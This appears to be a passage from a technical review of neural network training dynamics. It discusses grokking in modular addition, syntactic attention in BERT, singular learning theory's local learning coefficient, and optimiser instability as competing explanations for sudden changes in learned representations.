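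All of this shows that early training influences the final network, but it also limits how well early errors can predict the outcome. A change of $10^{-7}$ in the weights would almost never alter the confusion matrix at that moment, so two networks with the same early errors can later become measurably different. Errors from before the boundary can't account for those differences. Errors from after it should be a more reliable guide, but some of the features may already have formed by then, and it would be simpler to look at them directly.

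It is less clear that the differences involve features. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the disagreement rate between two independently trained networks was close to their test error. Two networks that each get 8% of pictures wrong would then disagree on about 8%, and those may be the difficult pictures. Two networks with a high barrier between them could also share features, since blending fails if the same features are in different units. Running a crosscoder on such a pair would show whether a disturbance at step 100 changes which features form or only which units they end up in.

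One informal hypothesis links these findings by comparing feature formation to crystals forming in a solution. Crystals begin as tiny clusters, most of which dissolve. A few grow large enough to survive, and the solid later rearranges into a more stable form. Similarly, an untrained network would contain many weak and nearly interchangeable detectors. Those that happen to reduce the loss most would receive the strongest gradients and outgrow the rest, which weight decay would slowly remove. This account is consistent with Pinson's race and with the early sensitivity to small disturbances, but it is only an analogy, and it was developed with such findings in mind, so they don't test it independently. It also implies that chance selects among equivalent detectors, in which case the errors of the whole network might not indicate which one will survive.

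### Training on broad groups first

Researchers can also use a confusion matrix to plan a coarse-to-fine curriculum. They train one network, group the classes it confuses most, and train a second network on the groups before the individual classes. In the four-class example, the second network would first learn "animal" and "vehicle", then continue training from those weights on the four original labels.

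If the second network ended up more accurate than one trained on four labels throughout, this would show that the groups were useful and that the order of training matters, but not that the errors predicted any feature. Confusion reflects how similar the pictures are, so groups taken from WordNet or from comparing the pictures directly might work equally well. Training with random groups of the same sizes would test whether the choice of groups matters, and every network would need the same total number of training steps. If the confusion matrix came from a fully trained network, the curriculum would not involve early errors.

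An improvement would also be somewhat surprising, since networks learn broad groups first even without group labels. Training on the groups explicitly might mainly stabilise the first few epochs. It might also do harm, because the network would not be trained to separate cats from dogs during the most sensitive period of training. The results with merged CIFAR-10 labels suggest that this risk is limited, because the original classes remained distinct inside each merged class even after 1,000 epochs. However, the merged classes had little in common, and a network may keep cats and ships apart more readily than cats and dogs.

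A small change to the curriculum would make it a better test. For the first few epochs, half of the runs could use a single label for cats and dogs, and the other half a single label for cars and vans. All runs would then train on the four ordinary labels. They would see the same pictures and differ only in which distinction they could ignore at the start. If cat–dog features later formed at different times or in different directions in the two halves, it would mean that early failure to separate a pair has a lasting effect on its features. If they did not, any correlation between natural early errors and later features would more likely come from a common cause.

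## Why representations can change suddenly

In the linear theory, a network stays near a saddle point until a growing mode becomes strong enough to have a noticeable effect, and then it changes quickly. Researchers have proposed other causes for real networks. A network may replace one solution with another, or acquire a structure that a later ability depends on. The change may also come from the shape of the loss around the current weights, or from instability in training. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, and some of these causes explain a jump in accuracy better than a jump in representation.

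### Memorising first, generalising later

Grokking is the best-studied case of one solution replacing another. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happened in a small network. The task was addition modulo 113, in which 70 + 60 gives 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all of these training pairs at every step, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

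The finished network adds numbers by rotating around circles. For a frequency $k$, it places the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then combines the angles of the two inputs and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is eight too high still scores 0.998. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is eight too high would score about 1.4. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

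Nanda and colleagues then computed two measures on earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, which keeps only the five frequencies in the output, measures how well the general solution would do alone. Excluded loss, which removes those frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, measures how well the network would do with memorised answers alone.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
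|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general solution developed over about 8,000 epochs while training and test loss barely moved. Test loss dropped when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general solution on new pairs. Suppose the general solution adds 4 points to the correct answer's score, and the remaining memorisation adds 5 to a wrong answer's. The network gets the pair wrong. If the interference falls to 3, it gets the pair right, although the general solution hasn't changed. Keeping only the five frequencies removes the interference, and accuracy measured this way rose before ordinary test accuracy did.

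The embedding and output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies, slowly at first and then sharply during the last of the three periods.

Memorisation needs larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while the general solution needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general solution once there is enough data. The experiments fit this account. Networks generalised sooner with stronger weight decay and never generalised without any regularisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could replace weight decay. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

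All five seeds finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times and settled on different frequencies. So runs that looked very similar early on ended up with different features for the same algorithm.

Competition between solutions explains why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain why learning is abrupt. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, which left it almost nothing to memorise. Training and test loss fell together, but still in steps, with a separate drop for each of the six output digits. When they limited training to 700 examples, test loss again fell later than training loss. They suggest that the drops come from circuits whose parts are useful only together. Each part receives a weak gradient until the others have begun to form, much as each layer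 of the linear network grows in proportion to the other.

### Grokking after 2023

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to the size of the weights in the two solutions. A simple calculation shows why size should matter. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\kappa$ the strength of weight decay. If weight decay were the only force on the weights, the time to shrink from the memorising solution's size to the general solution's would be about

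$$t = \frac{1}{2\eta\kappa}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{gen}}}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and $\kappa=1$, a tenfold reduction in $V$ takes about 1,150 steps, and halving either setting doubles that number. This is only a rough guide because the gradient of the loss also acts on the weights. In the paper's experiments, all 20 networks that learned modular multiplication grokked. With a modulus of 97, the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, which the paper attributes to a larger difference in size between the two solutions.

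The same theory predicts no delay when the memorising solution isn't the larger one. The paper reports this for sparse parity, a task in which only a few bits of a long input determine the answer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found no delay on sparse parity, but a 2023 study of 40 networks trained on a version with 3 relevant bits out of 40 found one. The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network groks.

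Other recent work supports this. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation, and cites another 2026 study in which the result depended heavily on the training procedure. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used many seeds and a 12,000-parameter network, memorisation came only slightly before generalisation. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) used 960 runs to study geometric constraints that make a network generalise earlier, and found that their effects depend on how they are combined.

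*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the most direct intervention on the circuit itself. Changing the learning rule affected whether a network grokked and how many neurons carried the periodic computation, which ranged from a small group to nearly all of them. Applying the same intervention to a network that had already grokked spread the circuit's outgoing weights over more neurons without changing test accuracy. A small, concentrated circuit therefore results from the training procedure, not from a requirement of the task.

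Nanda's progress measures, like most, depend on knowing the finished network, and the researchers say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. The measures don't transfer easily between tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies tracked progress well for modular addition, but that for multiplication the better indicator was whether the weights were biased towards sines or cosines.

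### One structure enabling or suppressing another

A network can also change suddenly because it has just learned something that other abilities depend on. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads in BERT specialised in grammatical relations shortly before the model's scores on a grammar test rose. They measured this specialisation by finding the head that best identified each type of relation, such as that between a verb and its object, and counting how often those heads' strongest links joined the right words.

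The intervention added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\max_h A^h_{ij} + \max_h A^h_{ji}\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, the sum runs over grammatically related pairs, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from word $i$ to word $j$. A positive $\alpha$ penalises such attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

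| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar, but the average score supports a weaker claim. Chance on the grammar test is 0.5, so the penalised network kept about 70% of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing. The penalty also discourages attention between related words in every head, so it may remove information that the network would have used for purposes other than grammar. Still, the researchers changed the attention pattern while the network was learning, which is a better test of whether grammar depends on it than removing heads from a finished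 model.

Competition between strategies also matters. When the researchers used a penalty to suppress the grammatical pattern, the loss dropped earlier than usual, at around step 6,000, as the network developed another strategy that seems to use context more diffusely. If they lifted the penalty well before that point, the grammatical pattern still appeared suddenly, and a short suppression made it appear sooner and more strongly. Longer suppression weakened the jump and eventually eliminated it. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models on every measure.

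The small benefit of suppression for 3,000 steps was no longer significant after longer training. The timing experiments are more informative because they show that one strategy can block another for as long as the researchers followed the networks. The jumps in these experiments also remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, so measurement is a less likely explanation for them.

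The strength of the attention pattern did not correlate with ability across ordinary training runs with different random seeds. The ability could still depend on the pattern if the network needs only a certain amount of it. Comparing finished models would therefore have missed the relationship that the intervention revealed.

### The shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, relates learning to how many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. A network's weights can often vary without changing its loss. Scaling up a ReLU unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones is an example. The local learning coefficient measures how restricted the weights are. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic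 factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$. If the loss is $x^2+y^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $x^2$, then $y$ can take any value, the acceptable region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $\lambda=1/2$. A loss of $x^4$ is flatter near its minimum, and $\lambda=1/4$. A low coefficient means a simple solution, in the sense that one can specify it without setting many weights precisely.

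Bayesian statistics gives every setting of the weights a probability in light of the data. For large $n$, the region around a solution receives a probability of about $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss. The first term is smaller for more accurate solutions, and the second is smaller for simpler ones. Suppose a simple solution has $L=0.30$ and $\lambda=20$, and a complex one has $L=0.29$ and $\lambda=40$. With 10,000 examples, $F$ is about 3,184 for the simple solution and 3,268 for the complex one, so the simple one has nearly all the probability. The two values of $F$ are equal at about 19,800 examples. Over a range of about 1,000 examples around that point, the odds move from roughly 90 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 90 to 1 against it. This sudden change has a precise definition, but it happens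 as the amount of data increases and does not involve gradient descent.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether the coefficient is also informative about ordinary training. At each checkpoint they sampled nearby weights and measured how much the loss rose on average, since a small rise indicates a low coefficient. They divided training into stages wherever the curve of the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network that matched. For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, they found:

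| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model learned to use earlier context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

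In the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the representation. This preparation was not yet visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The coefficient can detect some developments that the loss does not reveal, and researchers can use it without knowing beforehand what the network will learn.

A second transformer learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. For the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict the average. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples. It then became worse at handling unusually large inputs, while many weights near its output shrank to zero.

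Not all of these stages are abrupt. One lasts 39,000 steps, and the researchers located the boundaries on a logarithmic time axis. They looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, so a comparison with arbitrary boundaries would have made the result more convincing. Similar stages did appear with other seeds. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown a causal link. They also have no full theory of the stages in which the coefficient falls, including the language model's third stage. In the standard example, by contrast, the network moves to a more complex solution.

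Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to individual attention heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, varying only one head's weights at a time. The heads' curves were similar at first and diverged during training. Grouping the heads by the shapes of their curves reproduced a classification by function. Heads with a simple function, such as matching brackets, ended with low coefficients, and heads that had memorised many word sequences ended with high ones.

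The refined measure also gave the researchers a prediction to check. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and other structural patterns, as expected of a head partly specialised in code. This is better evidence that the coefficient reflects function than the matching of stages alone. However, the theory behind the estimates assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in mid-training, and nobody knows the true values for a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers.

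### S-shaped curves and phase transitions

Critics of this approach object that an S-shaped learning curve need not be a phase transition in the physical sense, which usually means that a different state comes to minimise some form of energy. The four-item linear network has S-shaped curves simply because its two layers speed up each other's learning. Induction heads could form in the same way, since they depend on previous-token heads.

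Supporters reply that the linear network's curves count as dynamical transitions, in which training moves from the influence of one critical point of the loss to that of another. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Critical points also matter in Bayesian transitions, such as the switch at about 19,800 examples, so a dynamical transition may have an underlying Bayesian one. With enough data, the main check is whether the later state has both a lower loss and a higher coefficient, which researchers can estimate.

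The reply makes the claim testable, but passing the test wouldn't show that the Bayesian transition caused the jump or set its timing. The formula for $F$ doesn't include the learning rate, which strongly affects when networks change. For most networks, "phase transition" currently describes the shape of a curve, and calling the change a physical or Bayesian transition requires further evidence.

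### Unstable training and detours

Some sudden changes may come from the optimiser. One proposal attributes grokking to "slingshots", bursts of instability that occur with optimisers such as Adam. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in their two-layer transformers and could provoke them in one-layer transformers by lowering the numerical precision of the loss. But many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots, so slingshots aren't necessary for grokking when there is weight decay. They may matter more in networks trained without weight decay.

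Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, studied instability by comparing runs with 40 different random seeds on each of several tasks. They calculated 14 statistics from every checkpoint, such as the average size and the variance of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely each state is to follow another. The fitted model shows the different sequences of states that training can go through.

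For modular addition, some networks went straight from the initial state to the one with low test loss, while slower ones passed through one or two other states first. On the fast route, the overall size of the weights fell moderately, by 1.68 standard deviations, while the slow routes began with a fall of 0.59 or 2.08. This complicates the simple account of weight decay, in which shrinking the weights faster should always help.

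Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some networks converge without visiting it and time spent in it is associated with later convergence. For modular addition, a regression on the share of time in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in convergence time. But if every run has 100 checkpoints and enters its final state on converging, a run that converges at checkpoint 30 spends 30% of its time in earlier states, and one that converges at checkpoint 60 spends 60%. The regression would then fit perfectly whatever the earlier states were. Hu and colleagues state that they are not forecasting. The fork is better evidence than this fit, because it shows that runs differ in route as well as speed.

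The experiments on stability provide even stronger evidence. All 40 runs of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 followed the same route. When the researchers removed batch normalisation (which keeps activations in a standard range) and residual connections (which let signals skip layers), the route forked, and some networks stagnated for a long time before they began to generalise. Runs on the fast branch converged after an average of 3,530 steps, and those on the slow branch after 7,260.

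On modular addition, the opposite change of adding layer normalisation, combined with a second change to the training settings, made the transformer converge about 30 times as fast and removed the fork. The paper's text describes the second change as a smaller batch, but a caption describes it as a lower learning rate, so the second change's contribution is unclear.

These interventions show that the training set-up can create or remove long delays and sensitivity to the seed. They don't show that passing through a detour state causes the delay, because normalisation and residual connections affect much more than stability. The states are also based on statistics about the weights, not the activations. A change of state doesn't have to be sudden, because a hidden Markov model divides even a smooth path into separate states. The smooth result on the ordinary ResNet-18 is a reason not to assume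 that sudden changes are normal for image classifiers.

### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, researchers should check that the jump isn't an artefact of widely spaced checkpoints or an all-or-nothing score. The proposed causes lead to different predictions. The predictions in the table are based partly on the experiments and partly on the mechanisms, and nobody has tested them all in one network.

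| Cause | Random seed | Learning rate | Weight decay | Training data | Hidden change before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau near a saddle point | With small starting weights, mostly the same order | Halving it doubles the wait | Not needed | Strong patterns come first | Yes, a mode grows while still too weak to affect outputs much |
| Competing solutions | Timing and circuit vary | Halving it lengthens the wait | More brings the jump forward | More shortens the delay, then removes it | Yes, the general solution forms first |
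| One structure enabling another | Order stays the same | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Data must reward the first structure or the combination | Yes, and blocking the first structure weakens or prevents the jump |
| Change in the favoured region of the loss | Similar stages | No role in the Bayesian theory | Acts as a prior, with less influence as data grow | More data favours accuracy over simplicity | Possibly, as a change in the coefficient |
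| Unstable optimisation | Routes and timing vary widely | Lowering it may remove the delay | Not needed | No specific prediction | Yes, as erratic loss or weights |

Lowering the learning rate is one of the more useful ways to test why a sudden change is delayed. It should lengthen the delay if weight decay must first remove a memorised solution, but it could let the network converge sooner if instability is causing the delay. These explanations can be hard to separate when a researcher changes normalisation or batch size at the same time.

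Interventions support the explanations based on competition, enabling structures and instability. Changing the data or the regularisation alters grokking, and deleting the other frequencies reveals the general solution before it shows in test accuracy. Suppressing grammatical attention during training reduces later grammatical ability, and changing the architecture adds or removes detours. The saddle-point explanation has exact support in linear networks, where theory predicts the effect of changing the starting weights. For the local learning coefficient, the evidence described here on the cause of sudden change is correlational. Removing an attention head tested what the head did, not whether a change in the loss's geometry made it develop.

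Several causes can operate in the same network. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to continue repeated sequences of otherwise random tokens. A previous-token head is useless in this task until an induction head can read from it, so neither gets much of a gradient at first, and the loss stays flat and then falls sharply. This sharp fall occurred even with unlimited data. With only 512 training examples, the network memorised them first and generalised later, which delayed the abrupt change. An unstable optimiser could lengthen the delay in some seeds. Singular learning theory might describe the geometry of the solutions in a way that is compatible with all these explanations.
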